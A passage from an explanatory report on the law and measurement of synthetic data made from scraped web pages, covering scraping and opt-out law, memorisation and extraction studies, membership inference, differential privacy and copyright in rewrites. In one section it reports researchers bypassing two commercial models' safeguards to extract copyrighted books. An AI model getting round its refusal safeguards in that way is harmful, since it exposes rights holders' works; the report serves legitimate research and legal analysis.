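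Alsup's reasoning is quite favourable to dataset creators, because much of the web's text sits on platforms that didn't write it. One such platform, Reddit, sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025 for breach of contract, among other things (Reddit, 2025). Alsup's ruling does not bind that court. A blogger who owns her posts has less need of a contract claim, since she can sue for copyright infringement once she has registered them.

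### Computer-access law and logins

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer "without authorization". A website's owner can sue under it if the intrusion cost at least $5,000 within a year. LinkedIn cited this law when it ordered hiQ to stop scraping. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that scraping public profiles probably did not violate the Act, because hiQ had not bypassed a barrier such as a username and password. The court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, and it left open claims for breach of contract, copyright infringement and trespass.

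The law treats scraping behind a login differently. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held a company liable for accessing Facebook through users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the users had given permission.

The court returned to the subject in August 2026, when it set aside an injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity offers a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon inside a customer's password-protected account. Judge Smith (2026) explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the customer accessed Amazon, because the browser runs on the customer's machine and Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's directly. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, add that website owners can still pursue contract and tort claims. The decision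 is of little help to a company that scrapes from its own servers, because that company makes the requests itself. If it also logs in to an account to reach the pages, *Power Ventures* is the closer precedent.

### Getting past a technical barrier

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A successful plaintiff can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so a scraper that circumvents a barrier a million times could owe at least $200 million.

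Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, Mashable and more than 40 other titles, mostly without paywalls, argued that its robots.txt files were a technological measure controlling access to its content and that OpenAI's crawler had ignored them. Judge Stein rejected this argument in December 2025 (*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*), comparing robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". He held that disregarding a request is not circumvention, which requires something more like breaking in.

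Ziff Davis then proposed to add that OpenAI had encouraged publishers to use robots.txt, found that compliance hindered its work, and reconfigured its crawler to bypass the files. Three days after the first ruling, Stein refused the amendment as futile. Even on those facts, robots.txt stops a crawler only if the crawler's maker chooses to obey it. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog about the first ruling, suggests that scrapers could also cite that ruling against computer-access and trespass claims, since those may depend on whether a website has put up a technological "gate".

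Ziff Davis also alleged that OpenAI had released a sample of training data containing hundreds of complete articles with their copyright information removed, and that claim survived. A dataset creator who strips bylines and copyright notices while cleaning pages, then publishes the text beside the synthetic version, could face a similar claim.

Courts treat actual barriers differently. Google protects its search results with SearchGuard, which uses CAPTCHAs and other tests to block automated visitors. Reddit alleges that SerpApi, a scraping company, evades SearchGuard by imitating human users, and that Perplexity uses SerpApi's tool to collect Reddit posts from Google's results. On 31 July 2026 a federal court in New York let most of Reddit's circumvention claims proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the defendants argued that SearchGuard cannot control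 access to text that any person can read. The judge compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only residents.

The judge ruled that Reddit could sue even though its users wrote most of the posts, because the DMCA lets "any person injured" bring a claim. Perplexity could be liable alongside SerpApi because it allegedly set up and ran the searches itself, so a dataset creator that hires a scraping service may still be liable. The judge left open whether circumvention is unlawful when it doesn't lead to copyright infringement. If it is, a dataset creator with a good fair-use defence for the copying could still lose over how it obtained the pages.

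The court decided only whether the allegations were plausible, and the case continues. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*, reports that Reddit also faces antitrust counterclaims over its $60 million agreement with Google. The counterclaims allege that Bing, DuckDuckGo and other search engines lost access to Reddit in July 2024.

In July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi. PPC Land reports that she held Google could not use the DMCA to protect search results that contain no copyrighted material. Google amended its complaint to rely on content it licenses, and lost again in November. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses that the judge did not declare the scraping lawful, and that she gave Google until 30 November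 to supply the missing details. The New York judge distinguished the earlier California ruling because Reddit had described what its licence required Google to do, whereas Google had said little more than that it held licences. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that websites should write such duties into their licences. The Harwich blogger, who has no licensing partners, could instead put a CAPTCHA on the blog and might then have a claim that robots.txt would not give her.

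### Opt-outs under EU law

A request not to scrape carries more weight in the EU because the Article 4 exception doesn't apply when the rights holder has validly opted out. Under Article 4(3), an opt-out counts only if the rights holder has "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for online content. The directive's recitals give metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples.

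It is unclear whether website terms and conditions count as a machine-readable opt-out, since people write them in ordinary prose. One view is that prose is now machine-readable because language models can interpret it. Another is that a crawler needs a signal in a fixed format because it cannot study the legal pages of every site it visits. In the LAION case, the Hamburg appeal court did not accept prose terms as a valid opt-out for a download in 2021, but a court could decide differently about a scrape in 2026.

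Robots.txt is the safer choice, but a rights holder has to draft it broadly. In 2024 an Amsterdam court held that Dutch news publishers whose files blocked certain AI crawlers by name had not reserved their rights against a news-monitoring company whose crawler the files did not block. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories to use crawlers that obey robots.txt and to respect other suitable machine-readable protocols. Data protection regulators also consider robots.txt as one factor among several.

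A valid opt-out probably prevents commercial rewriting whether or not the courts decide that rewriting is mining. The opt-out removes the exception for mining, and if rewriting isn't mining, the exception never covered it and the creator of the synthetic data needed permission anyway.

### When someone else scraped the page first

Suppose Common Crawl stored the bakery post in 2023, the blogger opted out in 2025, and a dataset creator in France downloads the archive in 2026. Article 4 doesn't mention this situation. The blogger can argue that the exception applies to each act of copying separately, and that the creator copied the post twice after the opt-out, first by downloading it and again by putting it in a prompt. The creator can reply that an opt-out has to accompany the content, and that the archived page had none.

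The blogger seems to have the better argument, because nothing in the directive suggests that one lawful copy permits everyone else's later copies. It is less clear how hard a creator must look for her opt-out. The code of practice doesn't help much, since its robots.txt commitment covers crawlers run by or for a signatory, not ready-made archives.

A creator can check for opt-outs. Common Crawl archives the robots.txt files it collects, which show what a site's owner asked for at the time of the crawl. Fetching the current files would reveal later opt-outs. For *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, an academic study of an image dataset, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) retrieved more than 390,000 current files. Neither check helps if the creator has already made and published the synthetic data. The opt-out then comes too late to prevent the copying, and the blogger can object only to whatever remains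 of her post in the dataset.

### Newer standards

Several projects are trying to let website owners state what others may do with their pages. In 2025, an IETF working group on AI preferences began defining a shared vocabulary that sites can add to robots.txt or send with each page. Its 2025 drafts distinguished training AI models from search. A group of publishers and web companies launched Really Simple Licensing the same year. It adds licence terms, so owners can ask for payment as well as refuse. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known open licences, proposed "CC signals", which would let the steward of a collection ask AI developers for something in return, such as credit or a contribution.

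None of the versions published in 2025 had a separate term for making synthetic data. An objection to training comes close, but a creator who only rewrites pages can argue that it trains nothing and that the developer who later trains on the output never uses the pages. Really Simple Licensing and a similar scheme from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, also have a category for feeding content into a model. Taken literally, that category covers rewriting, but Cloudflare's examples are of chatbots that look up pages to answer users' questions.

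A website owner who wants to prevent rewriting would do best to refuse both training and AI input, and to add a plain sentence about synthetic data to the terms. In the United States, this would be only a request to anyone who has not agreed to the terms. In the EU, it could count as an express reservation, and Cloudflare states in its standard wording that it is one.

### How many websites object

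*Consent in Crisis* (2024), led by Shayne Longpre for the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI datasets, examined about 14,000 websites behind three large text collections. Robots.txt restrictions spread in the year to April 2024, and by the end of it they fully closed off about 5% of the text in C4, the collection that Maini and colleagues rewrote. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the share was 28%. Terms of use restricted about 45% of C4, and they often forbade what robots.txt allowed.

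Lee and colleagues made a more recent measurement, for images, using CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion web addresses of captioned pictures drawn from Common Crawl. In samples of the collection, they identified the 50 web domains that supplied the most pictures with English captions, which accounted for about 45% of the English-captioned entries. Two people read and classified each domain's terms. About 60% of the pictures from these domains came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping, but only 3.2% came from sites whose terms also mention AI. In a separate count, a third came from sites that limit use to personal, research or non-commercial purposes.

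The robots.txt results show how selectively website owners object to scraping. The table covers the smaller sample and counts pictures rather than sites, so one large site can shift a percentage a lot.

| Crawler named in robots.txt | Pictures from sites that name it | Share where the site bars it completely |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 578,498 | 93.1% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 353,324 | 88.8% |
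| Any crawler not named separately (*) | 475,139 | 3.9% |
| Googlebot-Image (Google image search) | 224,268 | 0% |

Most of these websites allow search engines and bar AI developers' crawlers by name. CommonPool lists the addresses of images but doesn't include the images, so everyone who uses it has to download them again. The usual download tool doesn't identify itself as any of the barred crawlers, so the rules don't stop it. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so the many sites that now bar its crawler, CCBot, probably added the rule after Common Crawl had crawled them. CommonPool still lists images on those sites, and its users continue to download them.

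The figures for terms of use are less certain because nearly half the pictures from the top domains were on hosting or content-delivery services. For those pictures, the researchers read the service's terms, but the page where a picture originally appeared may have had different ones. CommonPool doesn't record that page's address, so its users cannot check.

Some objections are attached to the pictures, as copyright notices or watermarks. Lee and colleagues estimated from their samples that about 122 million English-captioned entries in the full collection carry a copyright notice in the caption, the image or its metadata. They also checked 955 pictures by hand and found watermarks on 106. Nearly nine in ten of the notices they found were in the metadata, and few of those also appeared in the caption or the image, so anyone who checks only the captions will miss most of them.

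## How much of the source survives in the synthetic data?

Wording and personal details from a web page can reach a synthetic dataset in two ways. The generator may copy them from a page in its prompt, or it may reproduce them from a page it was trained on. When the page was in the prompt, the dataset's creator can compare it with the output to see what was copied. Text recalled from training is harder to check for, because few generators come with a list of the pages they were trained on.

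Studies of memorisation measure what a model recalls from training, and careful ones exclude text copied from the prompt. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that repeats the first line of a Harry Potter novel after a user has typed it in, which shows only that the chatbot follows instructions. But the novel's owner would still find the line in the output, so a low memorisation figure should give little reassurance to a dataset creator who puts whole pages in the prompt.

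### Measuring shared wording

The simplest measure is the longest run of consecutive words that two texts share. N-gram overlap counts how many of the runs of n words (often three or five) in the original reappear in the new text. Jaccard similarity ignores word order and divides the number of distinct words the texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

The invented sentence about the Harwich baker has 26 words: "Joan Pettifer opened her bakery in Harwich in 1998, and she will tell anyone who stands still long enough that sourdough rises better in the rain." A generator might rewrite it in any of these ways:

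- Light rewrite: "Joan Pettifer opened a bakery in Harwich in 1998, and she will tell anyone who stands still long enough that sourdough rises better in wet weather."
- Heavy rewrite: "Joan Pettifer founded a bakery in Harwich in 1998. She maintains that wet weather improves the rise of sourdough."
- Retold joke: "Stop moving near Joan Pettifer, who has baked in Harwich since 1998, and you will learn her theory of loaves and wet weather."

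| Measure | Light rewrite | Heavy rewrite | Retold joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest shared run | 20 words | 5 words | 2 words |
| Three-word runs that reappear, out of 24 | 19 (79%) | 3 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The longest run of words the heavy rewrite shares with the source is "bakery in Harwich in 1998", which is purely factual. The retold joke scores lowest on every measure but keeps the blogger's joke about standing still, which the heavy rewrite drops. Word counts are therefore a poor substitute for the American test of substantial similarity, which concerns protected expression.

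Embedding similarity comes closer to comparing meaning. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a formula compares the lists. All three rewrites would probably score high. But a high score doesn't distinguish a borrowed joke from a shared fact, and two independent reports of the same bakery opening might also score high.

How long a match must be depends on what it is meant to prove. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) searched a very large text collection for matches with scientific abstracts. The longest matching span averaged 12.2 words for text by people and 6.3 for text by chat-tuned models, so a short match with something on the web is unremarkable. Cooper gives the usual minimum for proving memorisation as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The light rewrite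 falls well short of that, although it keeps 23 of the blogger's 26 words. No such threshold is needed when the page was in the prompt, because the source of the words is already known.

In their case against OpenAI and Microsoft, the New York Times and the Daily News publishers seek judgment only on articles that pass two tests of their own choosing, PPC Land reports. At least 80% of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the defendants' copy, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words, a standard the light rewrite would narrowly miss.

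### What carries over from the prompt

Ordinary paraphrasing changes much of a text's vocabulary. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) compared documents with a model's rephrased versions. Jaccard similarity stayed below 0.6 on every dataset, and less than three-quarters of the original vocabulary reappeared.

Less of the source's wording survives when a model extracts only the facts. *Project Alexandria* (2025) used models to turn scientific abstracts into structured statements of fact. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the overlap in five-word sequences was under 3%, and most of the longest matches were stock phrases of scientific writing. With Qwen 2.5, the overlap was noticeably higher in the most similar 5% of pairs. A dataset creator who checks only the average could miss these closer matches, which are the ones a copyright owner would look for.

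How much of the source survives also depends on the model and the prompt. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) gave models an author's reviews and asked for a new one in the same style. GPT-5.2 Pro and Grok 4.1 produced 1 to 13 exact matches with a simple prompt and 1 or 2 with a more complex one. Some other models reused more text.

The most useful evidence on rewriting comes from *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026), by Amin, Das and colleagues at Google. They randomly split each of six public datasets, including tweets and readers' comments on New York Times articles, into two halves. They had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite every record in one half, with instructions to avoid reusing exact sentences and to leave out personally identifying information. The other half was a control, so if the rewrites match something found only in a control record, the match must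 come from chance or from Gemini's training.

They then searched for runs of 11 to 20 words that occurred in only one original record. In a finance dataset with many invented personal details, 26,602 such runs from the rewritten half appeared in the output, compared with 1,676 from the control half. For tweets, the counts were 127 and 1. These counts overstate the number of copied passages, because one 20-word passage contains 55 different runs of 11 to 20 words. They are also very small compared with the 50 million rare runs in the finance data. Still, an instruction not to copy clearly reduces copying but does not prevent it.

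### What a generator recalls from training

In closed-book generation, how much of the source can survive depends on how much the model has memorised. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models that anyone can download on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised even parts of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books in full, including the first Harry Potter novel, which the researchers could regenerate almost word for word from its opening words.

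Commercial services add safeguards against this. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four services in August and September 2025 with thirteen books, most of which they chose because Llama had memorised them heavily. They gave each model the start of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Two of the models refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

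To score the output, the researchers found the passages it shared with the book and joined those separated by only a few differing words. They discarded any passage shorter than 100 words, so the score leaves out coincidental matches but also some real copying. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Safeguards bypassed | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
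|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. Newer models have replaced all four. As a check, the researchers tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it, and failed at the first step.

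Famous novels are a special case because copies and quotations of them are all over the web. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested the effect of such repetition by prompting models with the start of a training passage and checking whether they produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, did so 0.9% of the time for passages that occurred once in its training data and 48.5% of the time for those that occurred ten times or more, though the second figure is rough because it is based on only 26 prompts. For OLMo 3, the rates were 0.2% and 2.8%. A model is therefore unlikely to reproduce a post that appears only on the Harwich blog, even if someone prompts it with the post's opening lines.

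Dataset creators usually ask for a text on some topic instead, and recall then seems to be even rarer. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) gave GPT models the titles and abstracts of published papers and had them write the rest. It compared the results with the real papers, ignoring any wording also found in the abstract so that copying from the prompt didn't count. Almost no shared 13-word runs remained. The longest shared runs were mainly reference-list entries, along with the papers' own titles and a widely reproduced table of statistics.

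Generating text from a detailed summary falls between rewriting and closed-book generation, and results from this method are disputed. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that models fine-tuned on novels could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book they had not seen in the fine-tuning. The researchers gave each model a detailed summary of a passage, asked for the full passage 100 times, and counted every match of five words or more with any part of the book. Cooper objects that a phrase like "two cups on the table" can match by chance, and that the summaries may have given the models some of the wording. He accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine.

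Cooper seems right that the headline figure doesn't measure memorisation. But a dataset creator who summarises pages and then has a generator expand the summaries follows much the same procedure. If a page's wording passes through the summary into the dataset, the page's author can still find it there.

### The count of 20 million chat logs

OpenAI argues in the newspapers' case that its models almost never repeat articles. According to PPC Land, its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim reproductions, or about one per 830,000 conversations. OpenAI says in its brief that the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words.

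Both sides also tried to make the models reproduce the publishers' text. OpenAI's brief reports that more than 68,000 outputs from prompts about 710 of the publishers' works contained no reproductions. Adversarial prompts aimed at 19 works recovered 2.3% of their text on average. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some on models that the public can't use. By OpenAI's account, they got partial reproductions of fewer than 2.6% of the works, averaging less than 4.4% of each work's text.

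The publishers mostly answer that the case is about more than what ChatGPT repeats. In their brief, they ask Judge Stein to find the defendants liable for copying at several earlier stages, starting with the collection of articles. They say their claims about outputs against OpenAI must wait until the court decides a pending motion for sanctions, so for now they press those claims only against Microsoft. Redactions hide much of their evidence.

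A rate measured per conversation also may not apply to synthetic data. Most people don't ask ChatGPT about a particular newspaper article, so few conversations are likely to reproduce one. Commercial services also have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text, while a dataset creator who runs an open model may have none. At OpenAI's rate, about 1,600 of FinePhrase's 1.35 billion samples would contain a reproduction, but the true figure could be very different because each prompt included a web page.

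### Testing whether a record was among the sources

Membership inference means trying to work out whether a particular record was used to make a model or dataset. The tester gives each record a score, which should be higher for records that were used. Researchers often summarise the test's accuracy as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen record that was used scores higher than a randomly chosen one that was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

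The comparison needs unused records that are otherwise like the used ones, and these are hard to find. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, using a single blogger's posts. They shuffled the posts, fine-tuned a model on some of them and ran a standard test that pools evidence from many texts. The test wrongly identified unused posts as training data, because small differences in topic between posts looked like signs of membership. They add that most tests of single texts barely beat guessing in a fair evaluation. The Harwich blogger would struggle to prove her case this way.

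Researchers who control the training can avoid this problem by planting test sentences, known as canaries. They write many canaries, insert a random half into the source data, and check whether a test can identify which ones were inserted.

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues applied this method to synthetic text in *The Canary's Echo* (2025). They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on film reviews or news articles with about 500 of 1,000 canaries mixed in, had it generate a synthetic dataset of the same size, and gave the tester only that dataset. The tester used the frequency of word pairs in the synthetic text to judge how probable each canary was. With each planted canary repeated 12 times, the test reached an AUC of 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news.

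The synthetic reviews reproduced hardly any of the canaries' wording. About five of a canary's 47 four-word sequences appeared somewhere in the reviews when the canary was in the training data, and about four when it was not. The evidence that a canary had been used came from slight shifts in which words occurred together, so a creator who searches the output for copied sentences would find nothing. A tester with access to the model itself could detect canaries far more reliably, with an AUC above 0.9. A canary had to occur 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the synthetic data alone.

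A stronger test in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) narrows that gap. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the Enron emails, a public archive from a collapsed energy company, with canaries planted among them. They generated 100,000 synthetic emails, trained a second model on those alone, and prompted it with the first 50 tokens of each canary. The second model completed some planted canaries significantly more often than unplanted ones, so information can pass through a synthetic dataset into a downstream model. Releasing only the synthetic emails still leaked much less than releasing the model that generated them.

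Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), cited by Meeus and colleagues, found that synthetic tables leak more about outliers, or unusual records. A generator fitted to bakery listings is unlikely to expose a shop with four staff in a small seaside town. But if one bakery in that town has 90 staff, a synthetic row with a similar number may be enough to reveal that the bakery was in the source data.

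Rewriting also makes sources harder to detect in a downstream model. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on original documents and on paraphrases of them, then tested for the originals. When they trained only a small set of added weights, the average AUC over eight tests was between 0.66 and 0.69 for the model trained on originals, depending on the dataset, and between 0.56 and 0.60 for the model trained on paraphrases. Also removing names, numbers and dates brought the average close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. When they retrained the whole model on paraphrases, the tests still reached 0.7 to 0.8. The model trained on paraphrases answered questions about the documents at least as well, on average, as the one trained on originals, so a failed test is weak evidence that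 a developer didn't use somebody's pages.

### People in rewritten web text

Amin and colleagues also looked for identifying details, such as names and account numbers, that belonged to only one record. Gemini removed nearly all of them, as instructed. In a dataset called Postings, which had about 33,000 such details, the synthetic data contained 116 from the half Gemini rewrote and 5 from the control half, which it never saw. The researchers call these chance matches "phantoms". In the finance data, the counts were 17 and 14, so the 17 matches are little evidence of leakage. A creator who counts every real-looking phone number as a leak will overstate the problem, though a chance match may still trouble the person whose number it is.

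More seriously, the meaning of the rewrites can reveal which records were used. The researchers took the records least like any others in each dataset and used embeddings to find the rewrite closest in meaning to each. The closeness of the match distinguished the records Gemini had rewritten from the others, with an AUC of 0.93 for the newspaper comments and 0.86 for the tweets. The word-pair test of Meeus and colleagues scored 0.51 on both. In one example, a reader had complained that football's governing body would never strip titles from Colombian clubs with drug money behind them. The rewrite contained the same complaint about the same clubs in different words.

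Results varied a good deal, and for the finance data the AUC was only 0.53. But the tweets and comments are the closest to an ordinary web scrape, and the originals of such text are often still online. Someone who reads an unusual rewritten comment can search for its substance and may find the original, with the writer's username beside it. Deleting names from the rewrite doesn't prevent this, because the opinion is distinctive. This matters for the EDPB's tests of whether data is anonymous.

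### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any test can find, including tests not yet invented. It requires that adding or removing one record hardly change the probability of any output. The number ε (epsilon) sets how much change is allowed, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. A second number, δ (delta), allows for a small chance of exceeding that limit and is normally close to zero.

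A developer can train a generator with differential privacy by capping each example's influence on the model and adding random noise at every training step. The privacy guarantee then covers everything the generator produces, however much text the developer samples from it.

The guarantee restricts membership inference directly. The true positive rate is the share of used records that a test correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of unused records that it wrongly accuses. For any test:

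true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Suppose a tester tolerates a false positive rate of 1%, and δ is close to zero. If ε is 1, then e^ε is about 2.72, so the test can identify at most about 2.7% of the used records. If ε is 8, then e^ε is about 2,981 and the calculated limit is about 2,981%. A limit above 100% is uninformative, and at this false positive rate that happens once ε passes about 4.6. For comparison, tests by Meeus and colleagues on ordinary synthetic text identified between 4% and 10% of canaries at the same false positive rate, with each canary repeated 16 times.

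Private training can protect data better in practice than the formula guarantees. Amin and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the finance data without privacy protection, and its output contained 492 identifying details from the training half and 271 from the control half. With private training at ε = 10, the figures fell to 15 and 11, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers' own tests found no leak in the privately generated data, although the older canary test detected a weak signal in one of three datasets. A creator can cite such results as evidence, but at ε = 10 there is almost no mathematical guarantee against a better test.

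The noise also reduces quality. Ertan and colleagues describe the loss as non-trivial and note that private methods need careful tuning and often struggle with large models. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained privately from the start, and said it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Some loss is unavoidable, because a generator that reveals little about any single page can't learn much about something that appears on only one page.

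Differential privacy also doesn't fit the usual way of rewriting web pages, in which a generator turns each page into one new page. Removing the bakery post from the sources then removes its rewrite from the dataset, and the definition forbids that kind of visible change. Amin and colleagues estimated that their rewrites of the newspaper comments leaked enough that ε could not be below about 5.3.

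Even where the guarantee applies, it usually protects one record at a time, and a web scrape may contain many records about the same person. If a developer trains with ε = 1 per page and twelve pages mention when Joan Pettifer opened her bakery, the limit for all twelve is ε = 12, which is no real protection. The generator may learn the date and repeat it without violating the guarantee. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting repeated canaries to measure how well a model protects secrets that several records share. To protect Pettifer, the developer would have to treat all the pages about her as one record, which is difficult when pages misspell her name or call her only "the baker on the quay".

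The guarantee also covers only the training in which the developer applied it. Most developers start from a model already trained on much of the public web without that protection. If the bakery post was in that earlier training, private fine-tuning won't stop the model from reproducing it.

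## Does synthetic text infringe the copyright in its sources?

A dataset creator may have a good defence for copying web pages but still infringe copyright with the text made from them. If a rewritten blog post takes too much of the original, the blogger can claim that the dataset itself infringes her copyright. She can bring that claim against anyone who copies or publishes the dataset, including a developer who never visited her blog.

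### Substantial similarity and derivative works

Under US law, a plaintiff has to prove actual copying, meaning that the defendant used the work to make the new one, and substantial similarity, meaning that the new work takes enough of the old one's protected expression. To assess similarity, judges discount facts, ideas and stock elements, then ask whether an ordinary member of the audience would see copying in what remains. Loeb & Loeb's *Nicassio v. Viacom* (2019) describes a case in which two stories shared a basic premise and some events that followed naturally from it. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with the lower court that this was not enough.

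In a rewriting project, actual copying is easy to prove because each source page was in a prompt. The parties will mostly argue about whether the output is similar enough to infringe. A paraphrase can infringe even without matching sentences if it closely follows the original's details, order and way of developing ideas.

The US Copyright Act defines derivative works as works "based upon" earlier ones, including any form in which someone may recast, transform or adapt a work. That definition seems to cover text that a model has rewritten from a source. But courts generally require substantial similarity for this right, as they do for the reproduction right, so a paraphrase in the same language usually infringes both rights or neither. The derivative-work right matters most for translations.

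### Four versions of one blog post

Suppose the invented post about the Harwich baker continued after its first sentence:

> Joan Pettifer opened her bakery in Harwich in 1998, and she will tell anyone who stands still long enough that sourdough rises better in the rain. The harbour pilots believe her. They have watched her prop the door open in a gale, nose out, like a dog in the window of a moving car. On dry days she sells 60 loaves and apologises for every one; on wet days she sells 90 and apologises for nothing.

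A generator could turn it into any of these:

- Close paraphrase: "Joan Pettifer started a bakery in Harwich in 1998, and people who linger will hear from her that sourdough likes wet weather. The harbour pilots are convinced. They have seen her hold the door open in a storm with her nose outside, like a dog at a car window. When it is dry she sells 60 loaves and says sorry for each. When it is wet she sells 90 and says sorry for none."
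- Translation: a French version of the whole passage, beginning "Joan Pettifer a ouvert sa boulangerie à Harwich en 1998".
- Questions and answers: "When did Joan Pettifer open her bakery? In 1998. How many loaves does she sell on a wet day? 90. What does she look like at the door in a gale? A dog in the window of a moving car."
- Bare facts: "Owner: Joan Pettifer. Town: Harwich. Opened: 1998. Loaves sold: 60 on dry days, 90 on wet days."

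The close paraphrase very probably infringes unless fair use excuses it. It changes many words but keeps the blogger's comparison with a dog, her joke about apologies and the order in which she tells everything.

The translation is an even clearer case, because Congress listed translation first among its examples of derivative works. A translation that also condenses the page can still infringe. In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), Comline had sold English abstracts of Japanese business news. The federal appeals court in New York held that most of the abstracts in dispute infringed, since they followed the articles' structure and gave the information in much the same order. Using a generator to summarise foreign news pages in English would be almost the same as what Comline did.

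The first two questions cover only facts, which nobody owns. The third extracts the blogger's simile. One simile from a long post may be too little to be substantial, but a creator who generates 40 pairs from every page could take most of a writer's good lines. The questions are also riskier if the page is fiction. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), the New York appeals court held that a quiz book of 643 questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld* infringed the show's copyright. The publisher said it had taken only facts, but the show's writers had invented those facts, so they were expression. Question-and-answer prompts are therefore fairly safe for news reports but much riskier for short stories and fan fiction, which are common in web scrapes.

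The list of bare facts is the safest of the four. The blogger would have a weak argument that her selection of facts is protected, because almost any account of a bakery would give its owner, town and opening date. Her argument would be stronger only if the list reproduced a long series of details that she alone had thought worth recording.

Judges have begun making similar distinctions for chatbots. In April 2025 Judge Stein dismissed a claim over ChatGPT's bullet-point summaries of articles from the Center for Investigative Reporting. The summaries differed from the articles in style, length and sentence structure. By November he had allowed authors to sue over ChatGPT's summary of the novel *A Game of Thrones*, which conveyed the book's invented plot and characters. That month another New York judge, Colleen McMahon, let publishers proceed against the AI company Cohere over summaries that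 they said were detailed enough to replace their articles.

### How Ross's training questions were written

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is the closest American case to synthetic data, because the defendant trained its system on text that other people had derived from the plaintiff's. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which briefly state each opinion's points of law. Ross set out to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from opinions. It asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

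Ross then bought training data from LegalEase. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes how LegalEase and a subcontractor produced about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant" according to how well they answered it. The drafters used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The passage they labelled "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The memos therefore drew on the editors' wording and on their matching of legal points to passages.

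LegalEase showed its drafters source documents and asked for training questions based on them, but told them not to paste headnotes straight into the questions. This assignment was much like that of a generator that receives a web page and a prompt asking for training questions and answers based on the page, with a warning against copying.

### The comparison of 2,830 questions

Thomson Reuters accused Ross of copying 21,787 headnotes. Judge Stephanos Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, ruled on a batch of 2,830. Ross's own expert had found that the memo questions for this batch closely resembled the headnotes, and that the headnotes differed considerably from the opinions. This hurt Ross's case because it made it less likely that the drafters had written the questions from the opinions alone, which would have been lawful.

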